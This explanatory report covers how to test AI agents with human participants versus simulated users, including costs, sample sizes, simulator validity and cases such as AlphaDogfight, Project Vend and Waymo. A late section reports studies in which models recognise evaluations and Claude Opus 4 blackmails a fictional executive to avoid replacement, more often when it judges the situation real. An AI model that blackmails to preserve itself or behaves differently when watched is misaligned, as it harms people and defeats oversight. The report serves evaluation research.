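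The price of a simulated customer depends on how much text the model reads and writes. Seshadri and colleagues report about 16 turns per simulated conversation, with an average of 13 words in each customer message and 55 in each agent message. If the simulated customer rereads 300 words of instructions and the whole conversation so far before writing each of 16 messages, it reads about 13,000 words and writes about 210. Language-model companies charge by the token, which is a word or part of one. At assumed prices of $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, the conversation costs about 4 cents. A model that reasons at length before each message would cost more. The developer also has to pay for the agent's side of the conversation, whether a person or a model plays the customer.

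Discarded conversations raise the cost of human trials. Zhou and colleagues tested their quality check on 51 conversations, and 36 passed. If the same share passed throughout, they needed about 700 conversations to get the 495 they analyzed, and each usable one would cost about $3.50 at the assumed rate.

What a developer wants to know, however, is the price of a discovery:

cost per unique failure = total cost / unique yield.

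The cost of finding a failure through human trials should include all the work needed to find it and to show that programs had missed it. Suppose a team runs 400 conversations with people at $2.50 each, for $1,000. The agent fails in 146 of them, about the same share as in Zhou and colleagues' study. An engineer paid $60 an hour spends ten minutes reviewing each failure, which adds $1,460, and 40 hours of preparation at the same rate add $2,400. If the team finds three failure modes that no program exposed, each has cost $1,620. Halving the participants' pay would only lower that to about $1,450, and might attract people who rush.

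The average can also hide diminishing returns. If another 400 conversations with no new preparation cost $2,460 and reveal one more failure mode, finding that one costs $2,460, even though the average for all four is $1,830. Whether to continue depends on the higher figure. If a study finds no unique failures, the average is undefined, and the team should report what it spent and how many trials it ran. The formula also counts a crash and a clumsy apology equally, so it makes sense to calculate the cost separately for serious failures.

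People occasionally test an agent for free. According to GamesBeat, 39,356 people played with or against OpenAI Five during its public event, for an average of two and a half hours each. At $12 an hour, those roughly 98,000 hours would have cost nearly $1.2 million. The players came because they liked the game and wanted to beat a famous opponent, and a company testing a refund agent can't expect the same enthusiasm.

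### How many trials are enough?

If a failure occurs in a fraction *p* of independent trials, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* trials is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For a 95 percent chance, *n* has to be about 3/*p*. The table uses the exact formula and the assumed prices of 4 cents for a simulated customer and $2.50 for a human one.

| How often the failure occurs | Trials needed | Cost with simulated customers | Cost with people |
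|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | $2 | $148 |
| 1% | 299 | $12 | $748 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $120 | $7,488 |

At these prices, finding a failure costs less with people than with simulated customers only if the failure occurs more than about 60 times as often with people. Adding 40 cents for the agent's own computing raises the prices to 44 cents for simulated customers and $2.90 for people, which lowers the threshold to about seven times. Some failures easily meet it because they depend on behavior that a simulated customer never produces, no matter how many conversations are run.

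OpenAI Five's public event shows how many games people may need to play before they beat an agent. The public won 0.58 percent of games overall, and at that rate they would need about 515 games for a 95 percent chance of at least one win. GamesBeat reports that the first win came after 459 games, a little over six hours into the event. If the chance of winning had been a constant 0.58 percent, the first win would have taken at least that long about 7 percent of the time. Players may have improved during the event, but bad luck could also explain the slow start.

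Comparing two failure rates takes many more trials than seeing one failure. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference between *p*₁ and *p*₂, at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

For the Delft study's published collision rates of 1 and 3 percent, the required sample is 7.85 × 0.039 / 0.0004, or about 765 merges per group. Counting each merge between two participants only once changes the rates to 1.5 and 2.75 percent and raises the requirement to nearly 2,100 merges per group, several times what the study had.

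These formulas assume independent trials, but 20 merges by one person are not independent. A reckless driver may crash several times and a careful one never. The usual correction multiplies the required number of trials by

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of trials per person and ρ measures how alike one person's trials are, from 0 (no more alike than different people's) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.05, a group in which everyone drives 20 merges needs about 1,490 merges and 75 people to match 765 independent merges. If ρ is 0.2, it needs about 184 people. Doubling the merges to 40 per person would reduce that only to about 168 people, who would all be more tired. Having the same people drive in both conditions, as at Delft, recovers some of the lost precision because each person serves as their own comparison.

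Seshadri and colleagues allowed for this in their statistics by grouping each participant's four conversations. In Zhou and colleagues' study, most people took part only once, so they had little time to get tired or learn how the agent behaves. But when one conversation about a difficult task fails, others about the same task tend to fail too, so three conversations on each of 165 tasks provide less evidence about new tasks than 495 conversations on separate tasks would.

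If only one person in 20 has the habit that causes a failure, a tester needs 59 people for a 95 percent chance of including someone with that habit, and extra trials from the first ten people won't help much. Finding a weakness like that of the Capture the Flag agents instead takes a few people with hours to practice.

### A large automated test and a small human one

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users to compare agents on a broad set of tasks, then having people complete a smaller set. The smaller set should cover every domain and include both easy and hard tasks. The evaluation team then reports whether the agents' ranking and the main conclusions still hold with human users.

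Suppose a developer has tested ten agents on all 165 τ-bench tasks with several simulators. For the human stage, the developer picks the top three agents and one from lower down. Including the lower-ranked agent means the human test could reveal that the simulators had rejected a good agent. The developer then chooses 24 tasks, half retail and half airline, with equal numbers of easy, medium and hard ones. Rerunning these tasks in simulation is worth the small expense, because a task may have looked hard in the original runs only by chance.

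If five people try each task with each agent, the human stage has 480 conversations. 120 people could complete them by each talking to every agent once. Every agent should come first, second, third and fourth equally often, so that practice and tiredness affect all the agents equally. At $2.50 each, the conversations would cost $1,200, not including review.

The human results can then correct the simulated ones. Say an agent succeeds in 78 percent of tasks with simulated customers. On the 24 chosen tasks, its success rate with people is 10 points lower than with simulated customers in retail and 18 points lower in airline. Weighted by the number of tasks in each domain, the difference is

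(115 × 10 + 50 × 18) / 165 = 12.4 points,

and the estimated success rate with people is about 66 percent. An unweighted average of the two differences would be 14 points, because it gives the airline tasks too much influence. The same method works for difficulty if hard tasks make up a larger share of the human sample than of the benchmark.

With 120 independent conversations per agent, the developer can reliably distinguish success rates about 17 points apart, such as 60 and 77 percent. Distinguishing 70 from 75 percent would take about 1,250 conversations per agent. Trials with people may therefore keep or reverse the order of two close agents by chance, so seeing which agent comes first is not enough to check the ranking.

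Resampling shows how reliable the ranking is. A program draws participants and tasks at random from the human data, allowing repeats, and recalculates the ranking, perhaps 1,000 times. If one agent ranks above another in 970 of those draws, the human data support that order, but a count of 600 would be inconclusive. For each pair of agents, the developer can report whether the human data confirmed the simulated order, reversed it or left it uncertain.

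Zhou and colleagues similarly checked their ranking of user simulators by retesting five simulators with an agent built on Gemini 3.1 Pro instead of GPT-5.2. Nine of the ten possible pairs stayed in the same order, and the two simulators that swapped places had been only 0.3 points apart. This is reassuring about the ranking, but the researchers didn't collect new human conversations with the second agent, so they compared the simulators' behavior toward the Gemini agent with people's behavior toward the GPT-5.2 agent.

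The developer should write down any conclusions other than the ranking before the human stage begins, and check each one separately. For example, the developer might conclude that the best agent succeeds at least 70 percent of the time, or that most of its errors involve refunds. Both could be false even if the agent stays in first place. Zhou and colleagues collected their human conversations in three batches from different people, so findings can also be compared across batches. A finding that appears in all three is less likely to depend on who took part.

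If people contradict a conclusion, the developer should run the next conversations where the disagreement is largest, for example on hard airline tasks, rather than across the whole benchmark again. If the developer also uses the human conversations to improve the simulator, Zhou and colleagues advise testing the new version against different people and tasks, since a simulator adjusted to match one set of conversations will resemble them.

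## Whether findings hold in deployment

A failure that people expose in a simulator may never happen after release, and an agent that passes the test may still fail in ways the test didn't reveal. Suppose that in a simulated merge, drivers often make an agent brake until both cars nearly stop. The drivers may have taken more risks than they would on a road because a crash had no consequences for them. They may be students in their twenties, while the agent will mostly meet middle-aged commuters. The simulated brakes may respond faster than real ones, or the simulated laser scanner may detect the other car too late. The finding may also hold at release but not a year later, if drivers learn that this kind of car always gives way and start cutting in front of it.

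These causes need different remedies. Recruiting older drivers, for example, won't correct a bad model of the brakes or make anyone afraid of a virtual crash. Schneider, Ratter and Bengler point out that repeatedly crossing a virtual street can reduce participants' motivation, and that scripted scenes usually lack the distractions of a real street. Adaptation after release is the hardest cause to test in advance, because it depends on what people tell one another about the agent. Even SearchBot's games on the Diplomacy website couldn't test it, because its opponents didn't know they were playing a program.

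### Relative and absolute validity

A driving simulator has *relative validity* for a measurement if a change in conditions shifts that measurement in the same direction as it would on the road. It has *absolute validity* if the numbers match too. *Beyond Basics* gives the example of drunk and sober drivers. Both groups might score differently in the simulator than on the road, but the simulator would still have relative validity if alcohol affected driving in a similar way in both settings.

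The same simulator can be valid for one measurement but not for another. In *Comparing treatment effects of oral THC on simulated and on-the-road driving performance*, drivers took a placebo or one of two doses of dronabinol, a form of the active ingredient in cannabis, and had their driving measured in a simulator and on the road.

| Measurement | Setting | Placebo | 10 mg | 20 mg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
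| Weaving within the lane (cm) | Road | 19.6 | 21.0 | 22.1 |
| Weaving within the lane (cm) | Simulator | 20.3 | 21.1 | 23.3 |
| Delay in following the lead car's speed changes (s) | Road | 2.75 | 3.70 | 3.20 |
| Delay in following the lead car's speed changes (s) | Simulator | 2.29 | 2.41 | 2.73 |

The weaving figures didn't differ significantly between the road and the simulator (*p* = 0.71), which the study presents as support for absolute validity. But drivers reacted significantly faster in the simulator (*p* = 0.03). The lower dose added 0.95 seconds to their delay on the road and only 0.12 seconds in the simulator. The drug's effect didn't differ significantly between the settings (*p* = 0.40), but the test's degrees of freedom imply only 11 drivers, so it could easily have missed a large difference.

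Researchers often declare absolute validity when they find no significant difference, but smaller studies are more likely to miss a difference that exists. A stricter method is to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, say 2 centimeters of weaving, and then show that the true difference is very likely smaller.

The *Systematic review of driving simulator validation studies* covers 44 studies that compared simulated driving with driving on a road. In about half of them the simulator achieved relative or absolute validity, and in a third it produced invalid results. More realistic equipment didn't consistently improve validity. *The Drives for Driving Simulation*, a review of earlier reviews, notes a lack of data supporting absolute validity.

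Simulators did especially badly at reproducing eye movements. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) reports that the review of 44 studies found only invalid results for where drivers look, however sophisticated the simulator. However, a separate study by Robbins and colleagues found that eye movements in a high-quality simulator matched those on the road in situations that demanded medium or high attention. This matters for the Delft merging experiment, where eye tracking supplied some of the best evidence that the controller was harder to deal with than a person. The Delft comparison needs only relative validity, since both kinds of partner drove in the same simulator, but nobody has shown that drivers on a real ramp would look longer at the controller's car.

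### A crosswalk and its virtual copy

*Behavioural gap assessment of human-vehicle interaction in real and virtual reality-based scenarios* (Martín Serrano, Izquierdo and colleagues, 2024) made this kind of comparison for pedestrians. Eighteen people, aged 24 to 62, crossed in front of an automated car at a real crosswalk at the University of Alcalá and at a copy of it in the CARLA simulator. Participants stood with their backs to the road and turned around when the car was about 40 meters away. The car approached at 30 km/h and braked either gently, at 0.9 m/s², or sharply, at 1.8 m/s². In half of the trials, a strip of lights on its front turned from red to green as it slowed. The car stopped in every trial except a warm-up, when it drove past.

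The researchers recorded how far away the car was when each person decided to cross.

| Change in the car's behavior | Effect on the real street | Effect in the virtual copy |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle braking instead of sharp | People crossed with the car farther away | Same |
| Lights on, gentle braking | People crossed with the car farther away | Same |
| Lights on, sharp braking | No significant effect | People crossed with the car farther away |

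The virtual crosswalk had relative validity for braking, but only partial relative validity for the lights. A developer who relied on the headset would have concluded that, when the car brakes late, the lights help people decide, but the test on a real street didn't confirm that. When the car braked gently, participants rated the lights as more helpful in the virtual version, and the researchers suspect that the lights were easier to see there.

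The distances matched less well. With the lights off, people on the real street decided to cross when the car was significantly farther away than in the headset, where they waited as it slowed down and came closer. In an earlier analysis of the virtual trials, *Digital twin in virtual reality for human-vehicle interactions*, Martín Serrano, Izquierdo and colleagues (2023) suggest that when the car braked sharply with its lights off, people held back until it had almost stopped. With the lights on, the distances in the two settings did not differ significantly. In all four conditions, people in the headset looked longer at the car while they crossed, and they walked slightly more slowly.

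To judge whether people were more cautious overall, the researchers combined four measures: the car's distance, the time before deciding, how safe people felt and how aggressive the braking seemed. They used Fisher's method, which turns the *p*-values from several tests into one number,

*X* = −2 Σ ln *p*ᵢ,

and checks how often chance alone would produce an *X* that large. With the lights off, the combined *p*-values were about 0.001 for gentle braking and 0.003 for sharp braking, which is strong evidence of extra caution in the headset. With the lights on, they were 0.28 and 0.74. But the method assumes that the tests are independent. When a car follows a fixed braking pattern, the time a person waits almost determines how far away it is at the end, so two of the four measures largely repeat each other. The combined figures therefore overstate the evidence, although the difference in distance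 with the lights off is significant without them.

Pedestrians' extra caution in virtual reality makes failures harder to find. A car that reacts badly when a pedestrian steps out early will meet fewer such pedestrians there than on the street. The real-world half of the experiment was also gentler than ordinary traffic. The car carried a backup driver and a supervisor with an emergency stop, it braked with a wide margin, and the participants knew they were in a study.

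Feldstein and Dyszak (2020) found the opposite bias in *Road crossing decisions in real and virtual environments*. They asked 30 people to step back when an approaching car made it unsafe to cross. In a VR headset, people left significantly less time before the car arrived than they did on a real street. On the street they judged by the time left, but in the headset they seemed to judge by distance and ignore speed. Someone who always steps back when the car is 30 meters away leaves 3.6 seconds if it is going 30 km/h, but only 2.2 seconds at 50 km/h. If an agent hits more virtual pedestrians at higher speeds, the headset may be part of the reason.

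The studies may disagree because their tasks differed. People at Alcalá could wait to see whether the car would stop, while Feldstein and Dyszak asked people to judge a gap. The headsets may also have distorted people's sense of speed differently. *Advancing VR Simulators for Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2024) cites a comparison in which most measurements barely differed between a real setting and its virtual replica, but people thought cars were going faster in the replica, which would make them more careful. No single correction will convert headset results into street results, so a team needs to check its own scene with its own equipment.

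### Linked simulators and ordinary traffic

For *Testing the Validity of Multiparticipant Distributed Simulation*, Kalantari, Lin and colleagues (2025) observed people on real streets who had not signed up for an experiment. The researchers had earlier connected two simulators at the University of Leeds and put 32 pairs of people through 40 trials each. One person drove, and the other walked across a room with a simulated street projected around them. The driver saw the pedestrian as a group of pink spheres. Either could go first, and the researchers told both to imagine that they were late for an important meeting.

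For comparison, sensors on light poles recorded two zebra crossings in Leeds for a week each. A program picked out 813 possible encounters between a car and a pedestrian. The researchers watched the videos and kept 562, removing sensor errors, large groups, and people who showed no sign of wanting to cross.

One of the real crossings had a refuge in the middle of the road, like the simulated one. In both settings, pedestrians went first more often when the car had longer to go before arriving, and the two sets of percentages had a correlation of 0.94. A correlation reveals whether two curves rise together, which makes it a test of relative validity. For the size of the differences, Kalantari and colleagues used Cohen's *h*,

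*h* = |2 arcsin √*p*₁ − 2 arcsin √*p*₂|,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of pedestrians who went first in each setting. Every value was below 0.35, which the researchers describe as small. But if 50 percent of pedestrians went first in one setting, an *h* of 0.35 would correspond to about 67 percent in the other. A developer who wants to know how often a car will have to yield might not call a 17-point error small.

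Drivers who let a pedestrian go first lost an average of 4.49 seconds in the simulator and 2.56 seconds on the street. The instruction to hurry may have led drivers and pedestrians to compete for the right of way, or drivers may have braked and accelerated differently in a simulated car. Repeating some sessions without the instruction would help separate these explanations.

Pedestrians in Kalantari and colleagues' study walked more slowly in the simulator, as did those in the Alcalá study. Kalantari and colleagues think their participants felt less at risk, while the Alcalá team thinks its participants were curious about the virtual car. A lower sense of risk can't easily explain both results, because the Alcalá participants said they felt less safe in the headset when the lights were off.

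The choice of participants can hide an effect, such as that of age. On the street, older people walked significantly more slowly. The simulator study found no effect of age, but its pedestrians were all between 19 and 34. An agent that learned crossing times from these pedestrians might start moving while a 75-year-old was still in front of it.

Kalantari and colleagues also took five mathematical models that predict who goes first and fitted them to the street data. The model that best predicted the simulator encounters was also the best for the two real crossings combined, though not for each crossing separately. This is encouraging for building simulated pedestrians from simulator data. However, both road users were people, so the study validates the human side of a test but leaves open whether an automated car would fail in the same ways.

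### From simulated dogfights to real aircraft

Few projects have tested agents against human opponents in simulation and then put them into real operation. The best-documented one is in air combat, where DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a contest between AI agents flying simulated F-16 fighters. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the opponents that the organizers built. The simplest flew straight and level. A scripted one could slow down suddenly so that a pursuer would overshoot, and the most advanced had trained by self-play. Eight teams entered agents, which fought these opponents and then one another.

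In August 2020 the winning agent, from the company Heron Systems, faced an experienced F-16 pilot with the call sign "Banger". The pilot wore a headset with a display that the organizers designed to match the information the agent received. Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory that hosted the event, announced that the agent won 5–0. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*, the pilot had watched the earlier fights and tried evasive maneuvers but never got to fire a shot.

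Against other programs, the same agent had 213 kills and 16 deaths. If each fight produced one or the other, it lost about 7 percent of the time. An opponent with a 7 percent chance of winning each fight would lose five in a row about 70 percent of the time. The agent lost some fights to programs and none of its five to the pilot, but five fights are too few to show that the pilot was the weaker tester.

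The pilots' comments were more useful than the score. Sandboxx's *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight* reports that the agent practically played chicken with its opponents, which human pilots said would break the rules for practice fights in real aircraft. In the simulation, the goal was to shoot down the opponent, and a collision couldn't hurt anyone.

Later agents flew on the X-62A, an F-16 modified for testing. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) says that the first flights, in December 2022, had no major problems but differed in some ways from simulation. The opponents on those flights were still simulated. In 2023, the X-62A flew against real F-16s flown by people, at distances down to 2,000 feet. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports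 that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. The safety pilots on board never had to switch the AI off during the dogfights.

Simulation had correctly predicted that an agent could fly these maneuvers, but some of what it had missed was physical. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the agents consistently beat people in simulation, but the simulation had no rule against overloading the aircraft's structure. The developers added one before the real dogfights. A human opponent in a headset probably wouldn't have exposed this gap by fighting the agent, because a turn that would damage a real aircraft looks like good flying in a simulated one that can't break.

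A second problem appeared in flight. In Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, a developer says test pilots found the company's agent too aggressive when it closed in to fire the gun. The pilots suggested limiting its closing speed according to distance, and the company says later flights were immediately safer and more precise. Pilots had also called Heron's agent aggressive in 2020, so they may have noticed an early version of the same fault. But the agents were different, and nobody has published a comparison that would show whether they shared the fault.

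Outsiders also can't check whether the win rate carried over, because the results of the real dogfights are classified. The flights were restricted too. Shield AI lists limits that include a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a separation of at least 1,000 feet, and *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A doesn't use real-world sensors or face uncooperative opponents. After a later set of flights, in a project called Have Remy, the team told Aerospace America that its method had carried agents from simulation to real life. The team was judging its own project, and its claim about the method as a whole doesn't show which simulated failures reappeared in the air.

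### A shop with real customers

Language-model agents can meet real customers with much less preparation. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in the company's San Francisco lunchroom, run by a version of its model Claude that the staff called Claudius. The shop lost money in its first phase, and mischievous employees talked the agent into selling things, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. According to an earlier Anthropic account, a series of orders for metal items began after one employee jokingly requested a cube. The agent was better at research, and quickly found two suppliers when someone asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk.

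A simulation in which customers only decide whether to buy at the listed price couldn't have exposed the discounts, because nobody could argue with the shopkeeper. People playing τ-bench customers might have missed them too, since each has a written goal and a single conversation. A better test would let participants haggle, come back the next day, tell others what had worked, and keep any bargain they got.

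The shop became profitable with newer models and tools, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that customer manipulation was still a significant problem. A developer who looked only at profit would have thought the shop was no longer vulnerable to it.

The customers worked for an AI company and enjoyed provoking the agent, so ordinary shoppers might cause such failures less often. People who could make thousands of dollars from a discount might cause them more often. The published accounts don't compare the shop with a human-piloted simulation of it, so they don't show how many of the failures a simulation would have predicted.

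### Driverless cars at a closed freeway

On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). Waymo says the incidents caused no injuries or collisions. In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, the company found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than with comparable human drivers, so an agent can have a good crash record and still mishandle road closures and police traffic control.

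A human-piloted test might have revealed the problem, but this is conjecture. It would at least have needed someone to play the highway patrol. An officer who slows traffic by driving across the lanes leaves gaps, and the agent has to recognize that it shouldn't use them even though there is room. The person driving the patrol car could vary its speed, its position and the size of the gap until the agent tried to pass. Other participants could play the drivers behind, whose waiting is a clue that the agent should wait too. The test would also have needed cones, signs and flashing lights, and simulated sensors that detected them as real sensors would.

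The Delft experiment had none of this, and more of the same merges would not have helped. Suppose a situation comes up once in 100,000 rides. In November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets, so its cars would meet the situation about five times a week. Forty people with 20 ordinary encounters each would have less than a 1 percent chance of meeting it once, so somebody has to think of it and stage it. Retired patrol officers and road workers might be better recruits for this than hundreds of commuters.

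After that, a script could probably repeat the closure more cheaply than people could. If the cars entered it because they failed to detect the cones, or because a map was out of date, human drivers would have added little, and testing the sensors or the map would have been more direct.

### Agents that recognize a test

Language-model agents may also behave differently in a test because they recognize it as one. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Claude Opus 4 could blackmail a fictional executive who planned to replace it. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of runs where it stated that the situation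 was real, and in 6.5 percent of runs where it stated that it was in a test.

That gap is large, but it doesn't prove that recognizing the test caused the better behavior. The researchers sorted the runs by what the model wrote, and the model may have been less likely to mention being tested in runs where it was already heading toward blackmail. Both studies also used models that newer ones have since surpassed.

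Having people play the customers might make a test harder for an agent to recognize. In the τ-bench comparison, people wrote very short messages far more often than GPT-4o did, so an agent could notice that simulated customers write unusually full sentences. But other clues would remain, such as an invented shop whose records contain only what the task requires, and a participant who copies phrases from the instructions may add another.

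No published study appears to have measured whether interacting with live people changes how readily an agent recognizes a test, or how it behaves as a result. A developer could measure this by running four versions of the same tasks, combining human or simulated customers with realistic or obviously artificial records. Another copy of the model could then read the transcripts and estimate how likely each was to be a test. Asking the agent during the conversation would suggest to it that it was being tested.

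### Counting the failures that recur

Nobody appears to have published a count of how many failures found by people in a simulator happened again after release. The count would be simple in principle. If *H* is the set of failure modes that people found in simulation and *D* is the set observed in deployment, then

recurrence = |*H* ∩ *D*| / |*H*| and coverage = |*H* ∩ *D*| / |*D*|.

Suppose people found 12 failure modes in simulation, deployment revealed 20, and 6 were on both lists. Half of the simulated failures would have recurred in deployment, but simulation would have exposed only 30 percent of the failures seen there. A team needs the first figure to decide whether to trust an alarming simulator result, and the second to decide whether the agent is ready for release.

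Developers fix the failures they find in testing, so no one can see whether those failures would have occurred in deployment. They also learn about some deployment failures only if someone complains. One way around the first problem is to test an agent that is already in use. Testers who haven't seen its incident reports could look for failures in the same version of the agent in simulation, and a reviewer could then compare their list with the reports.
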